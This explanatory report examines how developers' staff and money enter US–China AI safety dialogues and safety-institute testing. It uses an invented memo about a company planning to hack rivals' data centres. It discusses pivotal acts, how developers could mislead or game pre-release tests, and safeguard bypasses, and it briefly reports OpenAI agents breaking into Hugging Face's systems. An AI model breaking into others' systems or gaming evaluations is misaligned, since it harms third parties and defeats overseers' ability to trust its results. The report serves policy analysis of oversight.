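# How ties to frontier AI developers could spread distrust from one company's hidden plan to AI safety dialogues

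## What are these dialogue channels, and what counts as a hidden plan?

American and Chinese scholars, former officials and company researchers meet unofficially to discuss the dangers of advanced AI, and serving officials sometimes join them in a personal capacity. The two governments have also held occasional formal talks on the subject since 2024. Separately, AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models and study their risks, compare methods and results across borders. All of these channels need people who understand the most capable systems. Many of these people work for, used to work for, advise or take money from frontier developers, the companies that build those systems, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

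Suppose a newspaper obtained a memo written by the leaders of one of these companies. Once their AI is far enough ahead of everyone else's, they plan to use it to break into competitors' data centres in America and China and shut down the training of rival models, without asking any government first. While they were drafting the memo, two of the company's researchers were attending closed meetings with Chinese experts on how to keep advanced AI under control. The researchers may have known nothing about the plan, but their Chinese counterparts would still have to decide whether to come to the next meeting. They would also have to decide whether to keep trusting the convenor (the organisation that chose the participants and raised the money), which might hold a grant from the same company.

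The memo is invented, and nobody is known to have exposed such a plan at any frontier developer. A job, grant or advisory post at one of these companies is not a sign of bad faith. The question is whether those ties would spread the damage to channels the company does not run if such a plan did come out.

### Unofficial, mixed and official talks

In a Track II dialogue, experts from rival countries speak for themselves, not for their governments. (Track I is ordinary diplomacy.) Much of the appeal is that they cannot commit anyone to anything. A professor from Beijing can suggest a rule for reporting runaway AI agents without the foreign ministry having to defend it, and an American can call the rule unworkable without causing a diplomatic incident. Staff of American developers met Chinese experts on roughly these terms in Geneva in 2023. But ideas reach governments only if someone passes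 them on, so convenors look for participants with good access to their own governments.

Unofficial and official talks are only fairly loosely separated. In October 2026 Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, interviewed leading participants in US–China Track II talks, a former OpenAI engineer, a California state senator and people close to the Chinese negotiating team. Its *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What will the November China–US AI dialogue discuss?") then listed three likely directions for the next official session: a common grading of AI risks, rules on which incidents each side must report and how quickly, and a wider role for other countries. This suggests that the same people inform both kinds of talks, though it doesn't prove that officials took their agenda from the unofficial ones.

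A Track 1.5 dialogue mixes outside experts with officials who attend in a personal capacity. Ideas can reach government more easily because people who can act on them hear them directly. But officials tend to be more guarded than professors, and they have more to lose from their associations. If the memo in the scenario became public, a serving official might have to answer to a minister or legislature for private conversations with the company's staff.

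Only official talks can bind a government to a commitment or set up something like a hotline with duty officers at both ends. They are also the slowest to arrange and the easiest to cancel when the wider relationship worsens.

Many unofficial meetings run under the Chatham House rule. Participants may use anything they hear, but they may not reveal who said it, which organisation the speaker belongs to, or who else attended. For example, a Chinese participant can tell a ministry that someone at the meeting doubted whether developers could contain a stolen model, but not that the doubter worked for a developer. The rule protects candour and works well for most purposes. But although people in the room usually know who employs whom, the rule hides this from outsiders, who would want to know it after a hidden plan was exposed. A participant who wanted to clear a colleague by describing what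 that colleague had said would have to break the rule or get the colleague's consent.

### What AI safety institutes exchange

Britain opened the first AI safety institute in November 2023, and the United States followed within months. The two institutes are now called the AI Security Institute and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Their core work is testing models that developers give them access to, often before release and usually under a voluntary agreement. Staff check, for instance, whether a model can find and exploit software flaws, whether it gives useful help to someone trying to make a biological weapon, and how hard it is to get around its safeguards. They report the findings to the developer and to their own government, and publish some of them.

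Institutes cooperate partly by sharing test questions and scoring methods. They also run joint exercises, in which several of them run the same tests on the same model and try to work out why their scores differ. Scores can differ widely because they depend on how testers word the task, what tools they let the model use and how many attempts they allow. In 2024 the American and British institutes jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before or around their release. An international network of institutes has existed since November 2024, but China did not join at the start.

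An institute without its own access to a model has to take a partner's result largely on trust, because it can read the method but cannot rerun the test. This reliance on trust makes the exchanges resemble a dialogue, even though the institutes mostly share data.

### The official US–China talks

American and Chinese officials held their first talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans raised Chinese misuse of AI, the Chinese objected to American technology restrictions, and no second round followed. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) still called scepticism about such talks appropriate, and noted that former American officials shared it. Carnegie nevertheless backed President Trump's decision to put AI on the agenda for his May 2026 summit in Beijing with President Xi Jinping, because American models had begun to find security flaws that experts had missed for decades, and Chinese models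 would probably soon match them.

After that summit, Beijing confirmed a formal dialogue on AI governance, the South China Morning Post reported in *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026). China gave no date, and Washington had made no similar announcement when the think tank CSIS published *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*.

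The dialogue began in September 2026, inside the trade negotiations. The Chinese Ministry of Commerce's readout of the 20 to 23 September round, *商务部美大司负责人解读第八轮中美经贸磋商成果* (2026), named Vice Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as the two leads. They held a first exchange on the risks and benefits of AI, promised another by the end of November, and agreed to open a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Chinese officials call this the first AI dialogue, but Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) specified that it was the first under the trade mechanism. An earlier AI dialogue had taken place in Geneva.

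On the American side, Bessent described a proposal for each country to notify the other of AI incidents that bear on national security. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, pointed out that this fit poorly with the president's public statements. Trump had just told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejects any "globalist scheme" to control AI, and on the morning of his Washington summit with Xi he posted "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", meaning the Justice Department. Roytburg also noted that Bessent's mechanism resembled one that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had urged on the UN Security Council that week. The resemblance does not show that Anthropic shaped the proposal, but if Anthropic or a similar company fell under suspicion, someone in Beijing could easily link the company to the proposal.

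The September summit settled less than the headlines implied. According to *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), it ended without a formal AI agreement, though with plans for an incident line. The White House announced that the dialogue, named the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", would meet by November, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Nobody had said in public what would count as an incident or who would answer the line. An investor quoted in The Straits Times article *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* wondered whether a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash would qualify.

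In the same Straits Times article, the researcher Christopher LaRoche asked how Washington or Beijing would assure the other that it was not attacking deliberately if AI agents got into the other's sensitive infrastructure. LaRoche had accidents in mind. If a private company disabled Chinese data centres on purpose, the problem would be harder, because Washington would have to persuade Beijing that the attack was deliberate but not American policy. Bessent has already tried to separate a company's actions from its government's. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, he held OpenAI's management responsible, according to the Hong Kong Economic Journal's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談* ("Bessent says China and US will hold further AI safety talks in Shenzhen in two months").

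Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks and for AI to stay under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The next day Trump told reporters that the two had agreed on "joint guardrails", a reversal for him, but he did not say what they were or when anyone would negotiate them, KJZZ reported in *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Bessent added that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. No written statement after the talks included that agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

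*中美人工智慧對話 登場* ("China–US AI dialogue takes the stage"), a report in the Taiwanese newspaper UDN, gave 27 November as the confirmed date for the follow-up session of the Bessent–He dialogue. As of early December, it is unclear whether the two teams met that day, and the lack of news is weak evidence either way. Bessent had said beforehand that he expected to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release. If that happens, the official channel will do some of the work that safety institutes do with one another, and will rely on the same small group of experts.

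### The pivotal act

The plan in the invented memo is a version of what AI safety researchers call a pivotal act. The term comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and one of the earliest people to warn that advanced AI could kill everyone. He uses it for an action that greatly improves humanity's long-run prospects, which in practice means one that stops anyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. The first group to build a very powerful AI safely will not be the last to build one, the reasoning goes, and a more reckless competitor may be only months behind. On this view, a careful group has to use its lead to end the danger, because its own good behavior will not protect anyone from a competitor's AI.

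Yudkowsky's stock example is to "burn all GPUs", meaning to destroy the chips companies use to train AI. It is an illustration, not a proposal. In a comment under an essay by the AI researcher Andrew Critch, Yudkowsky explained that he had picked it "to be frank about these things being scary", since people find a vague plan less alarming.

Critch would rather reach a similar result through a process spread over many institutions and states, which could happen piece by piece. His sketch includes a distributed network of electromagnetic-pulse emitters that would shut down equipment running rogue AI. Yudkowsky asked who would control the emitters, and what would happen to countries that refused to have their computers monitored. Those are good questions, and a Chinese official would surely ask them too. The process would be less frightening than a secret plan only if the other side had a real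 part in running it.

In 2022, Critch objected to the unilateral act mainly because preparing for it causes trouble before anyone carries it out. A company has to build a whole project around the act, and other labs and institutions see what the project is for and become afraid. Frightened competitors are more likely to race and less likely to cooperate on safety. Critch therefore thought it a fallacy to judge a pivotal act by its results alone and ignore the earlier effects of intending to carry it out.

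John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, replied in the comments that this was the wrong comparison. He granted that the intention causes problems, but argued that the strategic question is whether aiming for a unilateral act lowers the chance of human extinction more than aiming for a joint one. He believed it does, by a wide margin, because one group acting alone is far more likely to get anything done, even after accounting for how everyone else reacts. As evidence for his pessimism about governments, he cited gain-of-function research, experiments that make pathogens more dangerous, which the world has not banned despite plenty of policy ideas and alarming demonstrations.

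Other commenters doubted the premise that acting alone is easier. One argued that every government would immediately treat the company as an enemy, and that chip factories can be rebuilt. The company would therefore need to hold off the world's armies and then more or less govern. Another expected the nearest state to seize the company as soon as its capabilities became known.

For the purposes of dialogue, Critch and Wentworth disagree less than they seem to. Wentworth grants that other parties would react badly to the intention but argues that it is worth it anyway. Neither offers a real case, since none exists, so the claim about fear rests on ordinary reasoning about how rivals behave. That reasoning is plausible, but it assumes that rivals can see the intention. A secret plan frightens nobody until it leaks. Rivals would then become afraid all at once, and they would also discover that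 the company's people had been discussing safety with them while the plan was hidden.

### Where a hidden plan begins and ends

A hidden plan is a company's undisclosed intention to act on its own, using advanced AI, to stop, disable or dominate its rivals. The definition covers any motive. A pivotal act aims to prevent catastrophe, while another company might want to cripple its competitors for money or power, but the rivals would have little reason to care which it was. The intention must be secret, so a developer that argues openly for an American lead over China does not have a hidden plan, even if the argument is unwelcome in Beijing. Nor does a company that only hopes to build the best model first. OpenAI's early "countries plan", as journalists have reported it, concerned dealings with governments, not disabling other developers. A government programme that enlisted a company would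 also fall outside the definition, because the company would not be acting on its own.

The hardest cases to classify would be leaked documents that only partly amount to a plan, such as one employee's speculative note about what to do with a decisive lead. The note would not be a statement of the company's intention, but it could look very much like one to outsiders reading it in translation. Safety researchers, including some at frontier developers, have debated pivotal acts in public for years. One defender of open debate, replying to Critch, suspected that many people who think a pivotal act is necessary already keep quiet about it for fear of the reaction. If so, an investigator who searched a developer's files might find private writing on the subject even if the company had never decided anything.

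## Who in unofficial AI talks has ties to frontier developers?

If a company's hidden plan came out, participants in every dialogue would want to know who among them had worked for the company or taken its money. For many dialogues, outsiders have no way to find out. Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat who has studied these talks at the research centre GovAI, cites a count by Concordia AI, a safety organisation based in Beijing, of 12 Track II dialogues on AI safety between China and the West. Public information about a handful of talks shows how the ties arise, but it isn't enough to estimate how many participants across all 12 have them.

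Some participants work for a developer. Others attend as independent academics but also have a role at a developer, for instance as an adviser, board member or part-time researcher. Ties can also be financial, as when someone with a stake in a developer helps pay for a meeting.

Convenors have good reason to accept such ties, since they need the companies' expertise. Scott Singer, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, convenes Track II dialogues on AI. Carnegie wants governments to work closely with developers too, while remembering that the companies have their own interests.

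### Employees who attend

In July and October 2023, scientists and policy experts from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian language model developer Cohere met experts from Tsinghua University and other Chinese state-backed institutions in Geneva. The Shaikh Group, a private mediation organisation that usually works on conflicts in regions such as the Middle East, arranged the meetings. The Financial Times made the talks public in January 2024.

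Other outlets retold the story, most fully in Firstpost's *US-based AI companies like OpenAI, Anthropic have been secretly engaging with Chinese* (2024). The participants discussed misinformation, threats to social cohesion and the need for more investment in safety research. They also discussed policy proposals related to the UN Security Council's first meeting on AI and the British AI summit of November 2023. Google DeepMind received a briefing but sent nobody. ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu did not take part. OpenAI, Anthropic, Cohere and Tsinghua declined to comment.

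Accounts differ on how far governments were involved in the talks. An unnamed negotiator said that the organisers had briefed the White House and British and Chinese officials beforehand, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Artificial intelligence, secret summit between US and Chinese companies*. The Asia Business Daily's *Advanced Technology Hegemony War US-China AI Safety 'Secret Meeting'* also reports that the three governments knew in advance. Firstpost, apparently paraphrasing the same negotiator, wrote that they supported the talks. The claim that they only knew is more likely to be right. The company staff were acting for themselves if the White House merely knew, but were closer to informal envoys if it backed the talks, in which case a hidden plan at one of their companies would look worse in Beijing.

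None of these accounts names an individual participant or the source of the money, so it is unclear how senior the company staff were or whether their employers covered any of the Shaikh Group's costs. The Italian headline describes a summit between American and Chinese companies, but the article mentions only Tsinghua and state institutions on the Chinese side.

As far as the reports show, company staff made up the whole Western side in Geneva. One participant argued that this was the point, because nobody could set international safety standards without this group's agreement, and others would follow if it agreed. But if the Chinese side had stopped trusting one of the three companies, few other Western participants could have continued the talks.

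Developers were much less prominent at the Singapore Conference on AI in April 2025, where more than 100 people from 11 countries met to agree on priorities for safety research. Singapore's government hosted it, and officials from several countries took part, so it was closer to a Track 1.5 meeting than a purely unofficial one. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) reports the results and lists the contributors and their affiliations.

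Of the 106 individual contributors, 11 are listed with a company that builds large AI models. Google DeepMind had four, OpenAI and Microsoft Research two each, and Anthropic, Meta and xAI one each. Chris Meserole came from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose founding members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The eight scientists on the planning committee, who designed the first draft, all listed universities or research institutes as their affiliations.

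Roughly one in ten is a modest share for a conference about technology that these companies build. Their influence on the text was probably somewhat larger than their share of the headcount, because the planning committee drew on research agendas published by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, alongside agendas from academics and governments. This is unsurprising, since the developers do a lot of the research, but it means the document would have contained their ideas even if none of their staff had attended.

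The contributors spoke in their individual capacities, though how much that means depends on the contributor's job. Singapore Conference on AI's *Participants of SCAI 2025* (2025) lists Johannes Heidecke, one of the two OpenAI participants, as the company's head of safety systems. Heidecke did not commit OpenAI to anything by attending, but other participants could reasonably expect someone in that position to know more about the company's plans than a research scientist would. News coverage did not preserve the distinction between individuals and their companies. Euronews (2025) reported that representatives of OpenAI, Meta, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had attended.

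### Who pays for the dialogues

Among unofficial AI talks, the International Dialogues on AI Safety have the best-documented funding. At these meetings, leading Western and Chinese scientists agree on joint statements about extreme risks. Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell and Ya-Qin Zhang convened the first one near Oxford in October 2023. FAR.AI, an American safety research organisation, ran it with Russell's centre at Berkeley and the Ditchley Foundation, according to *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023). Later meetings took place in Beijing, Venice and Shanghai.

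The convenor is now the Safe AI Forum. It began as a project inside FAR.AI and separated in the second half of 2024, as FAR.AI explains in *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks*. According to the forum, it receives no funding from any corporate AI lab. The funders' own records are consistent with this:

- Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer and investor, gave $500,000 for the dialogues in 2024, as recorded in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Initiative Committee*. The full grant list of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which organises much of Tallinn's giving, adds $580,000 for the forum in the same year, paid through FAR.AI. The 2025 and 2026 rounds contain nothing more for it.
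- Two grants worth $1,167,513 for the forum's work on AI policy appear, without a date, in Open Philanthropy's *Safe AI Forum Operating Expenses*.
- The Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* lists $300,000 for the dialogues in 2025 and $150,000 in 2026.

That comes to about $2.7 million. The true total may be higher, because other donors may not publish their grants. Some of the money may also have paid for the forum's other work.

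None of these donors is a developer, but Tallinn was an early investor in both DeepMind and Anthropic, according to Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026). The main donor to Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, is the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, who took part in Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. If Moskovitz's money paid for the Open Philanthropy grants, more than four-fifths of the traceable funding came from two people who had also invested in Anthropic.

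A gift from a shareholder is not a gift from the company, and Tallinn does not speak publicly as a company promoter. At a meeting in New Delhi in February 2026, he warned of a cut-throat race among the leading labs and called for a slowdown. He also argued that private investors now have little influence over these companies, because firms preparing to go public can easily replace any investor who objects. That seems plausible, though he is an investor himself. Still, a Chinese participant could notice that Tallinn may profit from Anthropic's success without believing that he controls the company.

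A suspicious reader would probably also notice how the Survival and Flourishing Fund made the $500,000 grant. Tallinn discusses such grants with two advisers, Andrew Critch and Eric Rogstad, and with a small group of anonymous voters who can approve or reject them. Critch has criticised unilateral pivotal acts, which makes him an unlikely ally of a company with a hidden plan. Rogstad was due to join a fellowship programme at Anthropic in 2026, two years after the grant, so a list of ties drawn up in 2024 would have missed that one. Outsiders cannot check the voters' ties because the voters are anonymous.

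Some developer money has gone to an organisation close to the dialogues but, as far as anyone can tell, not to the dialogues themselves. FAR.AI raised over $30 million in 2025, and *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* lists the AI Safety Fund among the principal supporters. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have all paid into this fund, as have Tallinn and the Packard Foundation, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*. FAR.AI and the Safe AI Forum are still in close contact, but they were already separate organisations in 2025, so the grant does not contradict the Safe AI Forum's statement about its own funding. A chart linking OpenAI to the AI Safety Fund, the fund to FAR.AI, and FAR.AI to the Safe AI Forum would show real connections but wrongly suggest that OpenAI's money had paid for the dialogues.

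Between 2024 and 2026, Tallinn's grants also went to at least twelve organisations that had someone on the Singapore list, including the testing group METR, the think tank RAND and Mila, Bengio's institute in Montreal, which received $4 million. Sixteen of the 106 contributors came from these twelve organisations, more than came from the developers. A general grant from an Anthropic investor to Mila is a very weak connection to Anthropic. If connections this weak counted against people, few independent safety researchers from the West would be left to invite.

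Convenors considered the politics of funding early on. *International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023), a guide for organisers, recommended money from non-partisan foundations, meaning mainly those without strong links to a political party or to a hawkish or dovish line on the other countries taking part. A donor with shares in a developer could easily meet that standard. The guide came out on 31 October 2023, the day the first dialogue met near Oxford. Fynn Heide, who co-wrote it, had helped to develop that meeting and later co-founded the Safe AI Forum.

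### Dialogues among former officials

The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University have run a dialogue on AI and national security for seven years. Its participants are former officials and other experts outside government. Two of the American participants, Ryan Hass and David Edelman, have served in government. In *From Geneva* (2026), a Brookings podcast recorded at a UN conference, they described a process based on mutual interest rather than mutual trust.

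Brookings lists Edelman's main post as director of a technology and national security project at MIT, and Hass runs the Brookings China centre. Neither affiliation is with a developer, and neither man mentioned company staff in the dialogue or said who pays for it. Brookings credits "a diverse array of funders" for its work overall, which leaves open whether any technology company helps fund the dialogue. The dialogue therefore looks more distant from the developers than the Geneva talks were, but mostly because so little information is available.

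A separate series of talks on military AI also brings together former officials. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who was the first director of the Pentagon's AI centre, attended its meeting in Thailand in May 2024. Another American participant explained in DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* that people like them can brief their old colleagues in government over a beer. The American team met Pentagon officials before the trip and planned to meet them again afterwards. This participant assumed that someone at every meeting was there to collect information on the Americans, but did not mind, because a report sent straight to Chinese intelligence would spread their ideas faster. The article names no organiser, funder or developer.

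These participants also have close ties, but to governments, and everyone in the talks expects that. A leak from an AI company would be less likely to reveal something unexpected about one of them to the others. But they may also know less about the most advanced models. Edelman stressed that no state has a monopoly on AI, because private companies largely invented it with help from academia.

### Independent researchers with a second role

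A participant list can miss a person's tie to OpenAI if the person also has a university post. The Singapore list gives Zico Kolter's affiliation as Carnegie Mellon University, where he is a professor. At the time he was also on OpenAI's board, which he had joined in August 2024, and chaired its safety and security committee. This was public, and many people at the conference probably knew it. But a reader who relied on the list would have counted Kolter as an independent academic, even though a board member is likely to know far more about a company's intentions than most of its staff.

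The list can also overstate a person's ties to a developer. Dan Hendrycks appears only under xAI, which he advised, although his main job was running the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit. This makes him look more like an ordinary company employee than he was. Including Kolter, whose ties the list understates, raises the number of Singapore contributors with a current role at a developer from 11 to at least 12.

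The convenor of the International Dialogues on AI Safety publicly lists Sam Bowman, who signed the Venice statement in September 2024, as both a member of Anthropic's technical staff and an associate professor at New York University. No other Western signatory gives a frontier developer as a current employer. Former jobs should also count when the worry is about loyalty or inside knowledge. By that standard, Geoffrey Hinton, who signed the Beijing and Venice statements, has a tie too, because he worked at Google until 2023.

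When convenors publish anything about participants, they usually give a name and one or two current affiliations. This leaves out former employers, shares, research grants and consulting fees. Former employees of developers may well hold shares that are worth more to them than their present salary. No public record shows a regular participant in the US–China dialogues taking consulting fees from a developer, but this is weak evidence that none of them does, because neither the consultant nor the convenor would normally have to report it.

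### The Chinese participants

Chinese participants have similar ties, and often ties to the state as well. Guest and colleagues expected participants from Chinese institutions to have closer government connections on average than the Americans, because the Chinese government has more political influence over universities and companies. They thought these connections could limit what Chinese participants were able to say and affect how others interpreted their words, but they did not want to exclude anyone for this reason.

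Their main example was the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which develops advanced models with money from the central government and the city of Beijing. They described it as a quasi-government organisation with arguably no American equivalent. Its founding chairman, Zhang Hongjiang, signed the first three statements of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, and two of its other leaders signed at least one. Two researchers from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, another state-backed institution that builds its own models, signed the statement in Venice. The laboratory also helped host the 2025 meeting in Shanghai.

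Several signatories come from Chinese companies. Zhang Peng, chief executive of the model developer Zhipu AI, and Li Hang, head of research at ByteDance, signed the Beijing statement of March 2024. Tang Jie, who signed in Venice, is Zhipu's chief scientist and a professor at Tsinghua, much as Bowman works for both Anthropic and a university. Ya-Qin Zhang, one of the four original convenors, is a former president of Baidu. Chinese developers are more visible in this series than Western ones, whereas Western developers were more visible in Geneva in 2023.

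Thirteen of the 106 individual contributors on the Singapore list came from Chinese institutions, including six from Tsinghua, two from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, two from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and one from the Beijing academy. None is listed under a commercial Chinese developer. Some may have had a second role at a company, as Tang does, but the list would not show it.

A Chinese developer could also have a hidden plan. American participants would then want to know what Tang or Li had known and whether the Chinese state had approved the plan. Closer government links would make the second question harder to dismiss, but they are also part of the reason to meet the Chinese participants. In Beijing and Shanghai, the scientists presented their conclusions to senior Chinese officials, and Ya-Qin Zhang said after the Venice meeting that many governments, including China's, had used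 the dialogues' statements to form policy, according to *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks*.

### What outsiders can find out about each channel

| Channel | Convenor | Known funders | Developer presence | What is public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva talks, 2023 | Shaikh Group | None named | Staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere; no large Chinese company | Press reports, without participants' names |
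| International Dialogues on AI Safety, since 2023 | Safe AI Forum, originally within FAR.AI | Tallinn, Open Philanthropy, Packard Foundation | One Western signatory from Anthropic; signatories from Zhipu AI, ByteDance and state-backed Chinese labs | Statements, signatories' main jobs, some grants |
| Singapore conference, 2025 | Singapore's government | No breakdown; government-hosted | 11 of 106 contributors listed under developers, plus an OpenAI board member | Contributors' names and affiliations |
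| Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, since about 2019 | Brookings and Tsinghua | None named for the dialogue | None named | Some participants and general themes |
| Military AI series, including Thailand in 2024 | None named | None named | None named | One American participant's name, themes and some discussions |

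## How do developers' people and money enter government safety testing?

AI safety institutes depend on frontier developers even more than the dialogues do. A convenor can hold a meeting without anyone from OpenAI, but an institute needs OpenAI's agreement to test its next model before release. Suppose the company with the invented memo had given the British institute early access to a new model while the company's leaders were drafting the plan. After the memo leaked, people would go back over the test to find every point where company staff had taken part.

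### A pre-release test, step by step

A government safety test begins with an agreement on access to the model. In May 2023 Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, got the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic to promise his government early access to their models, according to TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025). Officials then asked for the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which would have let them examine the models more deeply. The companies refused, partly because other governments would want the same. The officials soon dropped the request after realising they could run their planned tests through a chat interface.

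Access in Britain is still voluntary. The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025) promises the institute priority access to new models and joint research for three years, but it isn't legally binding. It also covers a possible version of Gemini for government departments and another based on England's national curriculum. A suspicious outsider could allege that a government hoping for these products would go easy on Google's models. The memorandum rules out any advantage for Google in government purchasing, but even without the products, the institute would have a reason to stay on good terms with the company because its access is voluntary. TIME reported that officials in 2023 thought it far more important to keep the companies friendly than to antagonise them. Geoffrey Irving, then the institute's chief scientist, said this was hard to avoid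 in a purely voluntary system.

The American institute signed its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. It added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026 and renegotiated the earlier agreements, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Rob Reich, a Stanford political philosopher who worked at the institute in 2024, doubted that the companies had needed much persuading to accept testing. In Reich (2025), *The Role of AISIs in AI Governance*, he pointed out that testing lets them say independent testers check their models, and might help them if someone sued after a disaster. He worried that people would mistake the tests for safety certification. Both institutes have insisted that they don't certify models.

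Once the two sides have agreed, the company supplies the model and the institute supplies the tests. A model on general release refuses many dangerous requests, so testers also want a version with the refusals removed, to find out what the model could do if someone got around them. NIST confirms that American developers often provide models with reduced or no safeguards. According to UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, testers also need regular technical discussions, before and during the test, with the company staff who know the model best. The staff explain what the model can do, how to get the best performance out of it and what the company's own tests found.

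These discussions probably improve the tests, but they also give the company its best opportunity to mislead the testers. Company staff could recommend a method they know works badly, or supply a weaker model than the one they use internally. The institute could catch some of this by comparing the results with those of earlier models, but it would struggle to detect a model the company had never mentioned. The American institute has tested some advanced models that remain unreleased, but a company with a hidden plan would have good reason not to disclose its strongest one.

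British officials worried instead that companies would watch the tests. Because the testers connect to the company's computers, its staff could in principle read the questions and train the model to pass. TIME reported a compromise in which the companies agreed not to log the tests or make individual testers identify themselves, and the institute agreed not to type in classified information. For instance, testers can find out whether a model could help with a dangerous virus by asking for equally advanced help with a harmless one. After a leak, an outsider could allege that the company had kept logs anyway, and the institute would find it hard to prove otherwise.

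Testers often have only black-box access to a model, which means they can put questions to it and read its answers but cannot examine the calculations inside it. They also have little time. UK AISI and Apollo Research, a private testing group, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026). In 2024, UK AISI estimated that even its lightest round of automated tests took one to two weeks, including checks and reporting. It may have become faster since then, but less than a week would still leave little time to follow up anything strange.

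Accounts differ on how much the British institute learns about the companies. UK AISI advertises "privileged access to their development approaches". But according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), its researchers receive no information about how the top models are trained and created. Both could be true if companies discuss their general approach but keep the details of training to themselves. Neither the general approach nor the training details would reveal a hidden plan. The institute tests for hacking ability, so it might well discover that a model could break into data centres, but it would have no way of knowing that the company's leaders intended to use the model on their rivals.

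The institute writes much of its report before the test starts. Its staff draft the methods, the format of the results and the headline statements they expect, and research directors and outside advisers review these drafts before the team receives the model. This makes it harder for a company to persuade the testers to score its model more leniently after seeing the results. The institute then reports its findings to the company before the model's release, so that the company can fix the problems. Xander Davies, who leads the team that attacks models' safeguards, told the newspaper that companies try to do this and then report back.

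Testers and developers can work closely together during government safety testing. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5*, after someone reported a way around the safeguards on Claude Fable 5, the company worked with the US government to train a better filter, and researchers from the American institute helped test it. This is a sensible way to fix a security problem quickly. But if Anthropic later fell under suspicion, a critic could allege that the government had tested a filter it helped train.

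Most of what the testers learn stays private. UK AISI said in *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024) that it would publish only a selection of results, to protect trade secrets and national security, and would keep the details of its methods confidential to prevent gaming of the tests. It also said it was not responsible for companies' decisions to release models. Sometimes outsiders don't even know a test has happened. The institute's pre-release test of Google's Gemini Ultra became public only when three people told TIME about it.

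The British and American institutes reported that people could routinely get around the safeguards in a version of Claude, and the British institute has found major gaps in every leading model it has tested. These published results are evidence against the allegation that the British institute hides bad findings to protect its suppliers. Given its secrecy, it could still have withheld something worse.

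### Staff who have worked for developers

Several of the British institute's leaders came from the companies whose models it tests. Jade Leung, its vice-chair and former chief technology officer, led the governance team at OpenAI. Pawan Mudigonda, one of two research directors, was a research scientist at Google DeepMind, where he worked on AlphaEvolve, a system for discovering algorithms. Irving also came from DeepMind. The chair, Ian Hogarth, was an early investor in Anthropic but sold his stake after joining the institute. The institute has more than 100 technical staff and advertises their industry experience to attract recruits.

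Outside the developers, there are few places to find people who can do this work. Someone who has trained a frontier model is more likely to notice when a company's explanation doesn't make sense. Apart from senior leaders, staff earn at most £145,000 a year, and many turned down packages worth millions of dollars at AI companies, according to The Star. Some call the job a government "tour of duty", which suggests that they expect to leave. An outsider could allege that testers who hope to work for a developer next will avoid offending one now. That incentive is real, but there is no evidence that anyone softened a result because of it.

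People also move in the other direction. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the American institute, left in early 2025 and joined Anthropic, one of the first two companies to sign an access agreement with it. Irving is leaving the British institute to start a non-profit for alignment research in California, and will stay on as an adviser, as he explains in *Reflections on AISI* (2026). When he moved into government, he thought he was giving up technical safety research, because he believed that most of the important work had to happen inside a company. He now considers this a mistake, made with his "AI lab blinders on". A team of former company researchers could likewise share the companies' assumptions about which dangers matter without favouring any company. This kind of influence is less sinister than divided loyalty, and probably more common.

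The American institute also used staff paid by outside organizations. Congress never gave it its own budget, and it began with what Reich called "couch change" from the Department of Commerce. Stanford lent Reich to the institute full-time from April 2024 to January 2025 and paid his salary. He joked that costing the government nothing was one of his main qualifications. American law allows outside bodies, often universities or foundations, to pay people who serve as government employees, an arrangement Reich admitted he found strange.

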